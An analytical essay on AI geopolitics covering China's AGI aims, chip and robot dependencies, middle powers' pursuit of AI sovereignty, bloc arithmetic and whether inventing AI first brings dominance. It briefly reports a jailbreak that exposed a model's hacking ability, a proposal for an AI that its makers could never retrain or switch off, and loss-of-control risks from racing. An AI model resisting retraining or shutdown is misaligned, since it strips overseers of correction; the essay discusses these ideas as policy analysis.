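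The Washington-based Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that Beijing does want AGI. It traces official interest in generalisable intelligence to China's 2017 national AI plan. In its reading, the Communist Party wants both frontier breakthroughs and AI throughout the economy, and believes that each supports the other. If that is right, putting chatbots in hospitals is not evidence that Beijing lacks interest in AGI.

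Both sides can cite the same official statement. In the spring of 2023 the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, stressed the "development of artificial general intelligence", according to a debate in ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*. The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI, so an American may read the statement as a declaration that China is racing to build human-level machines when Chinese officials may have meant software with many uses.

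Many Chinese scientists do want AGI but expect to reach it by a different route, through embodied AI, meaning AI in robots, drones and other machines that act in the physical world. *China's Embodied AI* (2025), from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, documents state support for this work, both as a business and as a path to AGI. It reports that leading scientists, including Ya-Qin Zhang and Tan Tieniu, think embodied AI is the most likely way to reach an early form of AGI, because such machines learn from endless data and run into real-world limits.

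ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes this as a movement that began among researchers short of compute and has been gaining influence with policymakers. If these scientists are right, China's factories would help improve AI as well as use it. The success of language models trained mostly on text is evidence against their view, though less so for manual work.

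Chinese companies may be pursuing AGI whatever their government intends. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the AI laboratory DeepSeek, said in 2024 that "our destination is AGI". In January 2026, leading figures from Zhipu, Tencent and Alibaba spoke at the AGI-Next Frontier Summit, held by a laboratory at Tsinghua University, according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*. But Brookings' *China Is Running Multiple AI Races* describes most Chinese developers as less interested in AGI than in making models efficient and widely used.

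The Chinese state's spending doesn't suggest an all-out effort. The four largest American cloud companies have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026 alone, nearly five times what China's start-up fund is supposed to direct over two decades. This comparison leaves out what Chinese companies and local governments spend, but a government that believed AGI would soon decide the contest would probably do more.

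Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, says he often hears that the United States can't slow down because China won't. If Beijing mainly wants AI for its factories, it may be less determined to reach superintelligence first than that argument assumes. But it could change its mind quickly after a breakthrough, and Chinese companies would already have people working on superintelligence. CNAS recommends that Washington prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first.

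### Chips, customers and factories elsewhere

China's most obvious weakness is its shortage of advanced chips. Liang said in 2024 that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Two years later, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, found that the shortage had become "a managed condition rather than a crisis". Chinese laboratories still want more good chips, and their engineers spend time adapting models to run on domestic chips. How far Huawei can fill the gap is uncertain.

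The chip shortage could keep China from making full use of its workforce just when those workers should be most valuable. Watching 105 million workers through cameras and advising each of them in real time would take an enormous amount of compute. With too few chips, China might have to direct only some of its workers or use weaker models. Part of its advantage in factories would therefore go unused until it could buy or make enough chips, or do the job with small, efficient models.

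China also depends on foreign robot makers, though less than it used to. Foreign companies sold 45% of the robots that China installed in 2025, and their sales grew faster than those of Chinese firms. In 2024 they supplied 69% of the robots in its car industry. The established makers are mostly Japanese and European, so American allies could in principle cut China off. But some foreign companies make their robots in China and have built up suppliers that Chinese firms have learned from. A ban would slow China's car industry for a while and give Chinese robot makers a larger market.

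Weak demand at home is another problem. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Chinese leaders' confidence about AI had grown while the economy that pays for it struggled, the first time since 2017 that the two had moved in opposite directions. Automation can make this worse if factories produce more than Chinese households can buy. Factories then export the surplus, prices fall, and other countries put up trade barriers.

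Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that the robot federation expects installations in China to grow by 5 to 10% a year through 2029, down from 20% in 2025. Annual installations would then reach 430,000 to 520,000, still more than half of the federation's forecast for the world. That growth is healthy but far from explosive. Weak consumer demand would matter less if factories mainly built other factories, or if the state bought weapons, but Beijing would then have to find the money and persuade households to keep waiting for higher living standards.

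The objection that would most weaken the case for China is that better AI could make its existing factories obsolete. A country with superintelligence might design plants that need far fewer parts and workers, and build them anywhere. Forethought considers a version of this possible, in which AI quickly develops advanced nanotechnology without an industrial explosion first, and China's robots and shipyards would then give it little advantage.

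New designs still need steel, motors, electricity and people who can get a production line working, and China has more of all of them than the United States. The designs would also be software, which spies can steal, and engineers can often work out a design from the finished product. If a new kind of factory took two years to build in Ohio and the plans reached Shenzhen after six months, China might build more of them first.

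## How Europe and other states could gain or lose power

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreigner use its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The reported reason was a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards that gave users its full hacking ability. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser, in the legal publication Lawfare, call this the first American export control on an AI model rather than on chips. Foreigners got the more widely used model back on 1 July. By then *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) had recorded calls for "AI sovereignty" from politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal, a centrist French presidential candidate, and Geert Wilders of the Dutch far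 right.

Analysts use the term "middle powers" for countries like France, Japan and India, which have real economic weight but can't match the United States or China. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that those two countries control about 90% of the compute behind frontier AI, and argues that no third country is on a credible path to independent frontier models. A middle power can therefore realistically aim only to become too useful to cut off, or to make cutting it off too damaging. It can try to hold a part of the supply chain that nobody else can replace, build what it can at home, trade energy and money for access to frontier AI, or join a bloc.

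### What AI sovereignty means

In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) define the term as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies. They model sovereignty separately from power. A country's AI power is the total compute it can use and the number of frontier models it can field, from both the latest generation and earlier ones. Its sovereignty has two scores, each from 0 to 1, for the fraction of that compute and the fraction of those models that are its own.

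Suppose one country has two units of compute at home and rents eight from American companies, while a second has only three units, all its own. The first has more than three times the power of the second, but its sovereignty score is 0.2, compared with 1 for the second. If the US government cuts off the rented compute, the first country drops to two units and becomes the weaker one. Clancy and Naugle compare this kind of dependence to an air force that flies foreign jets, which may be formidable until the supplier stops cooperating. Sovereignty protects against such a cutoff, but a government has to decide how much present power to give up for it.

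The cost depends on five inputs: accelerators (the specialised chips that do the calculations), electricity, water for cooling, data and skilled workers. As a country uses more AI, it runs short of one input and invests in more, but the new supply arrives after a delay that differs by input. A country with plenty of chips can still stall because it lacks the power or water to run them. Clancy and Naugle therefore expect growth to be fast at first and then level off. Foreign chips, models and engineers can postpone the levelling off, but using them lowers the country's sovereignty score.

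Each input also gives a rival a way to apply pressure. The rival can block chip exports, hack a data centre, hire away engineers, or stir up local anger about a new power line. It can also use bombs, as Iran did in the Gulf in 2026.

The model is a diagram of causes that does not quantify the links between them, so it cannot show which input a government should secure first. It also leaves out improvements in training efficiency, which would make sovereignty cheaper. The score depends heavily on what counts as a country's own. For example, a data centre in Bavaria full of American chips is safe from an order to switch off an AI model, but its owner still needs American permission to replace the chips.

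### Parts of the supply chain that nobody else can replace

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the circuits on advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the vast majority of the most advanced chips, including many that American laboratories use. Japan produces roughly 90% of two materials that chipmakers need, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners*. South Korea is a leading producer of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies data to AI chips.

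The power gained from controlling a key supply depends partly on how soon a refusal to sell would hurt. If TSMC stopped shipping, American laboratories would run short of new chips within months. If ASML stopped selling machines, existing factories would keep running, and the damage would build up as chipmakers failed to expand.

The United States is trying to reduce its dependence on foreign chip factories. TSMC has committed $165 billion to as many as six factories in Arizona, but the Council on Foreign Relations expects the American share of leading-edge chipmaking to reach only about 28% by 2032. Amodei and others expect AI to transform the balance of power before then. If they are right, American laboratories will still need foreign factories when it happens.

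An essay in Forethought's newsletter proposes that US allies use this leverage openly. They would keep supplying the United States with chips in return for access to frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies. If Washington refused, they would sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. The essay concedes that this is far outside what governments now consider.

The threat is also hard to believe from the countries best placed to make it. Taiwan could hardly arm the government that claims its territory, and Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands all rely on American military protection. Washington could also retaliate through its export rules, some of which cover equipment made abroad with American technology. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) therefore argues against threats and proposes instead that both sides recognise that they need each other and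 hold back. This is a weaker form of power, but these countries can use it without losing American protection.

### Building models and data centres at home

The cost of training a frontier model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited by Woodward and Rogoyski. At that rate, a budget that pays for a frontier training run today would cover about 2% of one in three years. Matching an existing model costs much less than building a leading one, because the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves roughly every eight months. A determined government can therefore always afford to stay about a year behind the frontier, but its adversaries may have more capable models.

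The EU has the largest programme of any democracy outside the United States. On 30 July 2026 it invited bids to build up to seven "gigafactories", large data centres for AI. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives the minimum sizes as 75,000 accelerators at each of four sites and 100,000 at each of the other three, or at least 600,000 if all seven are built. Colossus 2, a single American site, already has about 550,000, and Brookings expects the first gigafactories to open only around mid-2028.

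The headline budget for the EU's AI gigafactories is €30 billion ($34 billion), of which €10 billion is to be public money, according to the German broadcaster DW. Five American companies may spend more than $700 billion in 2026 alone, about twenty times as much. Open Future reports that the EU has firmly committed only around €1 billion so far, and that the rest of its share depends on the next long-term budget. Officials have also extended the November deadline for bids, with dates now running to February 2027, according to the EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

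The chips will mostly be foreign as well. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with three American companies, AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, to secure hardware for the sites. France has Europe's best-known model developer, Mistral, but Brookings points out that Mistral relies increasingly on Nvidia's hardware and on Microsoft for money and customers. European industry also pays roughly twice as much for electricity as American industry.

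Other governments have chosen narrower aims:

- **The United Kingdom** has given a Sovereign AI Unit £500 million to invest in British companies, according to Particle's *UK Pitches Sovereign AI With Middle‑Power Allies Ahead of June Hardware Plan*. That is less than a quarter of what a cluster of 100,000 advanced chips costs.
- **India** concentrates on use. It supports models such as Sarvam, trained on Indian languages for health and education, and already has national digital systems for identity and payments through which AI could reach hundreds of millions of people. It has very few data centres for its size and an electricity grid that needs heavy investment.
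- **Japan** has backed Noetra, a venture with 44 investors that is building models for robots and factories. It draws on decades of Japanese factory data but plans to train on about 27,500 Nvidia chips.
- **South Korea** pays domestic groups to compete with each other. Its government counts eight notable Korean models in 2025, compared with 59 American and 35 Chinese.

These programmes make more sense as protection against a cut-off than as attempts to catch up. Woodward and Rogoyski distinguish training a frontier model, which costs billions, from running a good existing model on state-controlled computers, which costs tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. A government can download an open-weight model, one whose files the developer has published, and nobody can then switch off its copy. Many of the best such models are Chinese, so this protection lasts only while Beijing lets companies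 publish new ones and Washington lets its allies use them. By July 2026 American officials were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese models.

### The Gulf states' trade of energy and capital for access

The Gulf monarchies have the money, land, energy and governments able to approve projects quickly that American AI companies need most after chips. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and has agreed with Washington on a five-gigawatt data-centre campus. All seven European gigafactories at their minimum size would together draw about one gigawatt, based on Woodward and Rogoyski's figures for a typical cluster. Saudi Arabia's state company HUMAIN plans to spend over $100 billion on 2.2 gigawatts of data centres.

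*Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight* (Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda, 2025) warns analysts against using market data to judge states whose rulers can fund projects that private investors would refuse. Its example is Neom, a planned desert city that Saudi Arabia kept funding while private investment lagged and planners cut parts of the design.

The UAE accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for American chips. The deal brought it closer to the frontier of AI but did not give it control, since the chips and much of the expertise remain American. The UAE still gets a lot of use out of the arrangement. In Microsoft's figures for the second half of 2025, the UAE and Singapore were among the countries where the largest share of people used generative AI, while the United States ranked twenty-fourth.

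Hosting another country's computers also makes the host a target. On 1 March 2026, after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain. Iran later threatened the UAE's $30 billion Stargate site but did not carry out the threat. Cheap drones could disable billions of dollars' worth of chips, so Gulf states need air defence as well as energy to host data centres.

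### The arithmetic of blocs

Whether an American-led bloc produces more than half of the world's output depends on which countries join it. The shares below are calculated from the IMF's October 2025 projections for 2026, at market exchange rates.

| Members | Share of world output |
|---|---|
| United States alone | 26% |
| With Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | 32% |
| With the EU and the United Kingdom, but no Asian allies | 47% |
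| With the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | 53% |
| With Canada and Australia as well | 57% |

Neither Europe nor the Asian allies alone can bring the United States' share above half, but Europe adds far more to the total. Without the EU, the full bloc's share would fall from 57% to 39%. Without Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, it would fall only to 51%, although the bloc would lose most of its advanced chipmaking.

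Even the full bloc has only about 39% of world output at purchasing power parity, which is a better guide than market exchange rates to what a bloc can build at home. Adding India would raise the share to roughly 47%. The West therefore has a majority of world production only when output is measured at market exchange rates, and a fall in the dollar or the euro could shrink that majority.

Together, the allies in the table account for 31% of world output, more than the United States and nearly twice China's 17%. They could in principle demand a lot in return for joining. But only the EU can deprive the bloc of its majority on its own, and it acts through 27 governments. South Korea accounts for less than 2% of world output, so its bargaining power comes from memory chips rather than the size of its economy.

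The United States has started to build a bloc called Pax Silica to secure supply chains for AI. It had 24 signatories after the EU joined in June 2026. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, relays a French complaint that the initiative would "colonize Europe". It also notes that the European Commission considers the Pax Silica declaration a political statement with no legal force.

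American officials may want to limit which other groups Pax Silica's signatories can join. According to Brookings, a draft State Department letter obtained by Reuters says that signatories cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own." The obvious target is a rival organisation that China launched in July with 29 founding members, one of which, Kazakhstan, has also signed Pax Silica. The wording could also cover an independent European-Asian project. Reuters could not establish whether officials would send the letter.

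Brookings wants middle powers to build such a project anyway, while staying in Pax Silica. Europe, Japan and South Korea would share the expensive parts, such as large training runs, and each would control its own applications. Because China would probably win a contest over price, they would concentrate on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and defence, where customers care who operates a system and will pay more for one they trust.

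Public purchasing could provide part of the money. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, so 1% of that would provide €20 billion annually, twice the public spending planned for the whole gigafactory programme. Brookings contrasts Airbus, which had a company responsible for delivery and firm orders, with Gaia-X, a European cloud scheme that spent years on standards without producing a rival to the American providers. It also acknowledges that the project would need several hundred billion dollars, while existing European and national funds might provide tens of billions.

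### How middle powers could become dependent customers

Middle powers may end up with very little bargaining power. Forethought's essay predicts that American companies will develop superintelligence first, and describes a scenario in which the United States produces, say, 99% of world output. That scenario assumes an industrial explosion that the United States wins, but middle powers could become more dependent on foreign AI even without one. Brookings describes a slower process, in which hospitals, ministries and factories build their work around foreign AI, their data accumulates in the supplier's systems, and their staff learn no others. Switching becomes more expensive each year, so the supplier can ask for more.

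Some of the ways states try to reduce their dependence on foreign technology may increase it. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) examines how AI companies sell "sovereignty-as-a-service", such as a national cloud or language model that the seller helps to run. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a CNAS index in which about 70% of national AI projects had a foreign partner, usually an American one. Real independence costs more. eWeek's *Europe's AI Sovereignty Push Gains Urgency After Anthropic Restrictions* reports an industry estimate that European cloud services can cost up to 40% more than the alternatives.

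China would gain from the same dependence. Wang (2026), in *EU tech sovereignty may be ‘illusion’ as China, US dominate AI*, reports that a Chinese academic expects middle powers to rely on either China or the US, and advises Beijing to make its products "indispensable" to them.

*Europe 2031*, a scenario in which Europe loses access to frontier models, ends with the continent "economically and politically sidelined". Caffarra (2026), in *'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, objects to how others use such forecasts. She thinks such alarm persuades Europeans to accept almost any terms for access, including favours to American cloud companies and foreign models on their factory floors. Her objection has force against anyone who treats access as the whole problem, because a country that gives up its industrial data to get a model has less to bargain with next time.

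Dependence need not make a country poor. Forethought's essay points out that AI creates value only when combined with factories, workers, brands and expertise, most of which are outside the United States. If several AI companies compete for customers, the buyers may keep much of the gain. American laboratories also earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, so cutting off allies would cost them money. But this commercial interest did not prevent the June order, and it would protect foreign customers less if robots and AI could replace foreign factories and workers.

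Countries that rely on another state's technology sometimes build their own when they fear losing access. The United States once deliberately degraded the civilian signal of GPS, its satellite navigation system, and kept the ability to deny service in a crisis. Europe, an ally, built its own system, Galileo, and China built BeiDou. Frontier AI is harder to copy because, unlike a satellite system, it has to become several times more expensive each year to remain useful.

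### Proposals to restrain both leaders

Some governments now talk of acting together. In a speech at Davos in January 2026, Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, called for middle powers to form coalitions issue by issue. In April the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told RUSI, a London defence institute, that Britain must shape its AI future or be "left at its mercy and whim". She wanted closer work with other middle powers alongside a "deep, close and enduring relationship with the US". Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) says that relying only on closeness to Washington "looks less sensible with every passing day".

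In the Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, Alex Capri calls for an alliance of middle powers to rein in both superpowers. Some AI safety researchers want such an alliance to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. They argue that middle powers would share the danger of an accident but have no say over the precautions. The alliance's strongest members would be the countries that supply chips and chipmaking machines, since they could slow both leaders by jointly refusing to sell them. Nearly all of these suppliers would have to take part in the refusal, and they would lose some of their most profitable exports.

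Forethought's essay considers an American superintelligence acceptable if its builders designed it to refuse any order to attack or subjugate other countries. Middle powers could then fall far behind economically and still govern themselves. The essay acknowledges that this safeguard would bind the United States only if Americans could never retrain, replace or switch off the system, which means handing lasting power to an AI, and that outsiders would have to verify all of this. To secure the separate exchange of chips for access to American AI, it suggests that allies demand "kill switches" that could destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew that access. It is hard to imagine an American president agreeing to this while the United States was still in the stronger position.

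The essay also argues that middle powers should press their demands early, because their leverage will shrink as the leaders pull ahead. So far their governments have mostly used that leverage to ask for access. Emmanuel Macron led talks on letting "trusted partners" use the most advanced American models when the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in France five days after the June order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

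## The case that inventing a technology first does not bring dominance

Governments that settle for access to other countries' AI hope that using it well will matter as much as inventing it. Segal finds this hope in the EU, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea in *The AI Balance of Power*. Economic history partly supports it, because the technologies that transformed whole economies took decades to do so, and the countries that led in the newest industries did not always gain the most.

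The argument is that a technology adds to a country's power only when people put it to work. AI has uses in nearly every industry, as electricity did, but each industry has to reorganise before it gains much. Meanwhile, rivals can learn the technology too. The country with the most people who know how to apply it comes out ahead, and the next big technology may require different skills and so favour a different country.

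### Leading industries and general-purpose technologies

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that inventing a technology first does not bring dominance. He studied past industrial revolutions for lessons about AI, and told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that all the evidence pointed away from the standard view that it does.

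That story is the leading-sector account, which a review from the IMF (2024) associates with historians such as Paul Kennedy. It holds that a country rises by dominating a few new, fast-growing industries and collecting the profits before other countries catch up. Ding thinks general-purpose technologies, which nearly every industry can use to improve its own work, matter more. In an interview with the think tank EIG (2024), he named electricity, the steam engine and the computer as the usual examples. Electric cars, by contrast, are a valuable industry but do little to raise productivity in industries such as banking.

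| | Leading-sector account | Ding's account |
|---|---|---|
| **When the technology matters most** | Early, while one country dominates a new industry | Decades later, when most industries use it |
| **What puts a country ahead** | Inventing first and keeping the profits | Spreading the technology more widely than rivals do |
| **Where the growth comes from** | A few industries | Most of the economy |

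Electricity shows why a new technology can take so long to raise productivity. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but American factories gained little productivity from electric motors until the 1920s. Many early adopters replaced their steam engine with one big motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power around the building. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. The economist Paul David used this history in 1990 to explain why computers had not yet made offices much more productive.

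Ding told ChinaTalk that a great power needs an economy that is both large and advanced, and that great powers rise and fall because new technologies let some countries grow faster for longer. If a country grows one percentage point a year faster than its rival, its economy will gain almost 50% relative to the rival's over forty years. That is enough to change which country is strongest, but the rival has decades to respond.

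### Britain, the United States and Japan

In the first industrial revolution, Britain led the world in cotton textiles and steam power. Ding argues that the spread of machinery through many industries mattered more than either. France trained a stronger scientific elite, but Britain had many mechanics who could build machines, adapt them to new trades and repair them.

Before the First World War, Germany made most of the world's synthetic dyes and led in chemistry, the high-technology industry of the time, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding credits machine tools and interchangeable parts, which American manufacturers used to make goods such as guns, sewing machines and bicycles. American colleges also trained large numbers of mechanical engineers, few of whom were known for inventions.

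Japan is the hardest case for the leading-sector account to explain, because it succeeded at what the account recommends and still fell behind. In the 1980s it excelled in semiconductors, computer hardware and consumer electronics, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, the Foundation for American Innovation's review of Ding's book, summarises his explanation that Japan did not do so because American employers used computers more widely, drawing on a broader base of software engineers and computer scientists.

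These winners shared what Ding calls "skill infrastructure", the schools, training and professional standards that produce many competent engineers rather than a few brilliant ones. He supports the case studies with statistical analysis, but three industrial revolutions are a small sample, and a historian who already knows the winner has some freedom in choosing which technology to call decisive. Japan's financial crash and ageing population may also have held it back. The cases are good evidence that leading in the newest industries isn't enough for dominance, but weaker evidence that engineering skills determine which country achieves it.

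They are also less reassuring than they seem, because someone born in colonial India could spend their whole life under a British dominance that historians now call temporary.

### What Ding infers about China

Ding concluded in his book that the United States is "at present" better placed than China to build the skills that AI requires, because it can more easily spread computer scientists and AI specialists across its economy. This conflicts with the common view that America leads in inventing AI and China in applying it. China's government wants AI to be adopted, but setting AI+ targets doesn't produce the engineers small companies need to make AI useful. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* also expresses doubt that China's emphasis on diffusion has given it an advantage so far.

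Ding's forecast for America is also open to doubt, because the country ranks low in Microsoft's figures on AI use. Those figures count people who use AI at all rather than companies that have reorganised around it, so they don't refute him. But they suggest that having the best laboratories has not made Americans the most likely to use AI. China's use of robots also shows that it can spread some technologies on an enormous scale.

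### Turning capability into force and influence

CNAS similarly argues that the United States or China would still have to convert AGI into wealth, power and influence. If so, a country that reached AGI second could gain more from it than the first by converting it more effectively.

Armed forces would have to do a lot of work to turn a new technology into military power. *The Path of Most Resistance*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that AGI could bring strategic surprise only if a military integrated it into its capabilities. A companion essay, *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, considers the two main ways AGI might outperform human commanders, by making better decisions and faster ones, and concludes that political and military realities would make both less revolutionary than they sound. For example, an AI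 might plan an invasion in a minute, but the ships would still take as long as before to cross the strait.

Gaining influence from an invention is even harder. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted just four years, and argues that AGI would have no finish line, because rivals would keep copying and improving it. Even while it lasted, the nuclear monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948. OpenAI has more reason than most to stress the power of its own technology, but its February 2026 paper on international security says general-purpose advances and long-run economic shifts have often affected the balance of power more than particular weapons have.

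### Turning capability into output

Wealth is easier to measure, and so far AI has added little to it. American spending on data centres and the equipment inside them has reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that this spending alone had raised American GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. The estimate rises to about 0.6% when it includes the stock market boom that came with the spending.

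The effect on American output is small because most of the equipment comes from abroad. Spending above its earlier trend reached 1.3% of GDP, but about one percentage point of that went on imports, which don't count towards GDP. Some of the first gains from America's lead have therefore gone to the countries that make its chips and servers.

Furman's 0.3% estimate measures the effect of Americans' spending on AI and excludes any productivity gained from using it. He thinks AI has begun to raise productivity, but he calls the signs of this "debatable and not large".

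Furman explained why in July to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet. Most companies have not really adopted AI. Some have become less productive for now because they are paying people to work out how to use it and have not yet benefited. Perhaps 10% of companies have worked it out and gained a lot. He expects productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% a year to 2.5%, rather than to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. Over twenty years, workers would become 1.6 times as productive at 2.5% growth and 6.7 times as productive at 10%.

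Federal Reserve economists found much the same pattern in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They report that AI use is growing rapidly, but that most firms use it lightly or not at all. American productivity growth has picked up, but they think the causes mostly predate generative AI. They also think AI has the three marks of a general-purpose technology: it spreads widely, leads to further inventions, and keeps improving. They expect that most of the transition is still to come, as Ding's history would suggest.

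### Where the gains go in software

AI should have spread fastest in software, since programmers adopted it early and software needs no factory. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier and compared their output. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that finish a task alone.

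| Stage of production | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as much |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. AI can write code much faster than people, but people still have to decide what to build, check the code and approve the result. If they can't work any faster, unfinished work piles up.

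Demirer and colleagues summarise this with an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can stand in for another. An elasticity of zero means that the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. They estimate 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which is low. Suppose a stage of production depends equally on AI's output, A, and human effort, H, and both start at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, the stage produces:

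Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling A while H stays the same raises Y by 21%, and even making A infinite raises Y by only 26%. The equal weights are for illustration, but any weights give the same kind of ceiling. As long as people remain necessary and the elasticity stays below one, further improvements in AI eventually add almost nothing to Y.

Customers may be another bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues also found that, in four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, the number of new apps had risen but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. The data don't show whether the extra apps are poor or people haven't found them yet.

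These results support only cautious conclusions. The data exclude most software that companies write for their own use, which would include tools that help an AI laboratory train its next model or an army plan its supplies. The data also come from tools that companies have since improved. Releases rose by 10% with autocomplete and by 20% with agents working alongside programmers, so better tools did lead to more finished software. A 30% increase in releases would also be an excellent result for almost any earlier technology.

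### If AGI could do the adopting

People had to learn how to redesign factories around electric motors, and training enough engineers took a generation. An AGI could study a company's records, redesign its procedures, write the software it needed and then do much of the work. The AGI would itself provide the skill infrastructure that Ding describes. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) considers this possibility and argues that AGI may differ from earlier general-purpose technologies in ways that let a leader turn an early advantage into a decisive one.

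Separate work from RAND compares a "Tool World", in which specialised AI systems help people do their jobs, with an "Agent World", in which AI systems operate autonomously and can replicate themselves. In its model, embracing agents could make the economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. Nearly all the evidence on slow adoption comes from conditions close to the Tool World, so it may be a poor guide to the Agent World.

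A leader might not need the rest of its economy to adopt AI. If AI improved AI research, a laboratory could use one model to build a better one without waiting for banks and hospitals to reorganise. Segal thinks that rapidly self-improving systems, combined with enormous costs, could leave middle powers permanently behind. None of the technologies in Ding's cases, such as the steam engine, could improve themselves in this way.

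The reply is strong where work is digital and one company controls the whole process, but weaker where a hospital must prove that a treatment is safe, a bank must stay liable for its loans, or a town must agree to a power line. AGI could prepare an application, but somebody else would still have to approve it. New companies might avoid some of this delay by designing their operations around AI from the start, as new factories could be designed around electric motors, though they would still need customers and permits.

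Easier adoption also might not favour the country that invented AGI. If the skills came with the software, a country with few engineers could use AGI almost as well as a country with many, as long as it could get the models and the compute to run them. America's broad base of computer scientists, on which Ding's optimism rests, would then matter less, and the outcome would depend heavily on whether the leading country could withhold the technology.

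### Evidence that would separate the two views

Small productivity gains today don't settle the dispute. Ding would expect them in the first years of any general-purpose technology, and people who expect AGI to handle its own adoption would expect them until AI is good enough to do that. A surge in productivity twenty years from now would also fit both views.

A better test would repeat the software study with each new generation of agents. If people remain the bottleneck, the amount of code will keep growing rapidly while the amount of finished, widely used software grows slowly. If AI is taking over the later stages, releases and use should start to rise nearly as fast as code, without people spending more hours on review. An estimated elasticity above one would be especially informative, because the formula would then have no ceiling and more AI could keep raising output even if human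 effort stayed fixed.

Comparing countries would help too. Suppose two countries can buy the same models and as much compute as they want, but one has far more trained engineers. Ding's theory implies that the country with more engineers should pull ahead. If AGI does the adopting, the gap should shrink, and each country's compute use should explain more of the difference in growth. The share of companies with large gains, which Furman puts at perhaps 10%, should also rise within a few years rather than over decades, even among companies with few technical staff.

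National statistics could still miss the change that matters most for dominance. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes a future of "bounded and jagged" AI, where adoption matters more, from one of superintelligence, where even a narrow lead could be decisive. The first sign of superintelligence would probably be that models inside a few laboratories needed less and less human help to build their successors. GDP might look ordinary for some time afterwards, and other governments would learn of the change only if the laboratories told them or their own spies discovered it.

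## The case against racing for dominance

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that anyone who believes even a narrow lead in superintelligence could be decisive should be especially afraid of a race to build it, although that belief makes racing look like the safe choice. The title refers to calls for an AI version of the Manhattan Project, the crash programme that built the first atomic bombs. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended such a programme for AGI.

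Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. The first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers.
2. States know this, and they care above all about their own survival.
3. A state that sees a rival getting close therefore has reason to attack the project or steal from it.
4. A system that could defeat every army would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and the speed that produces such a lead makes losing control more likely.
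5. Whoever controls the system inside the winning state has the same advantage over their fellow citizens.
6. Racing therefore endangers the security and freedom that the racers want to protect.

Katzke and Futerman do not defend premises 1 and 2, which they take from people who want to race, such as Aschenbrenner. They claim only that the dangers follow if the premises are true.

### War, loss of control and power at home

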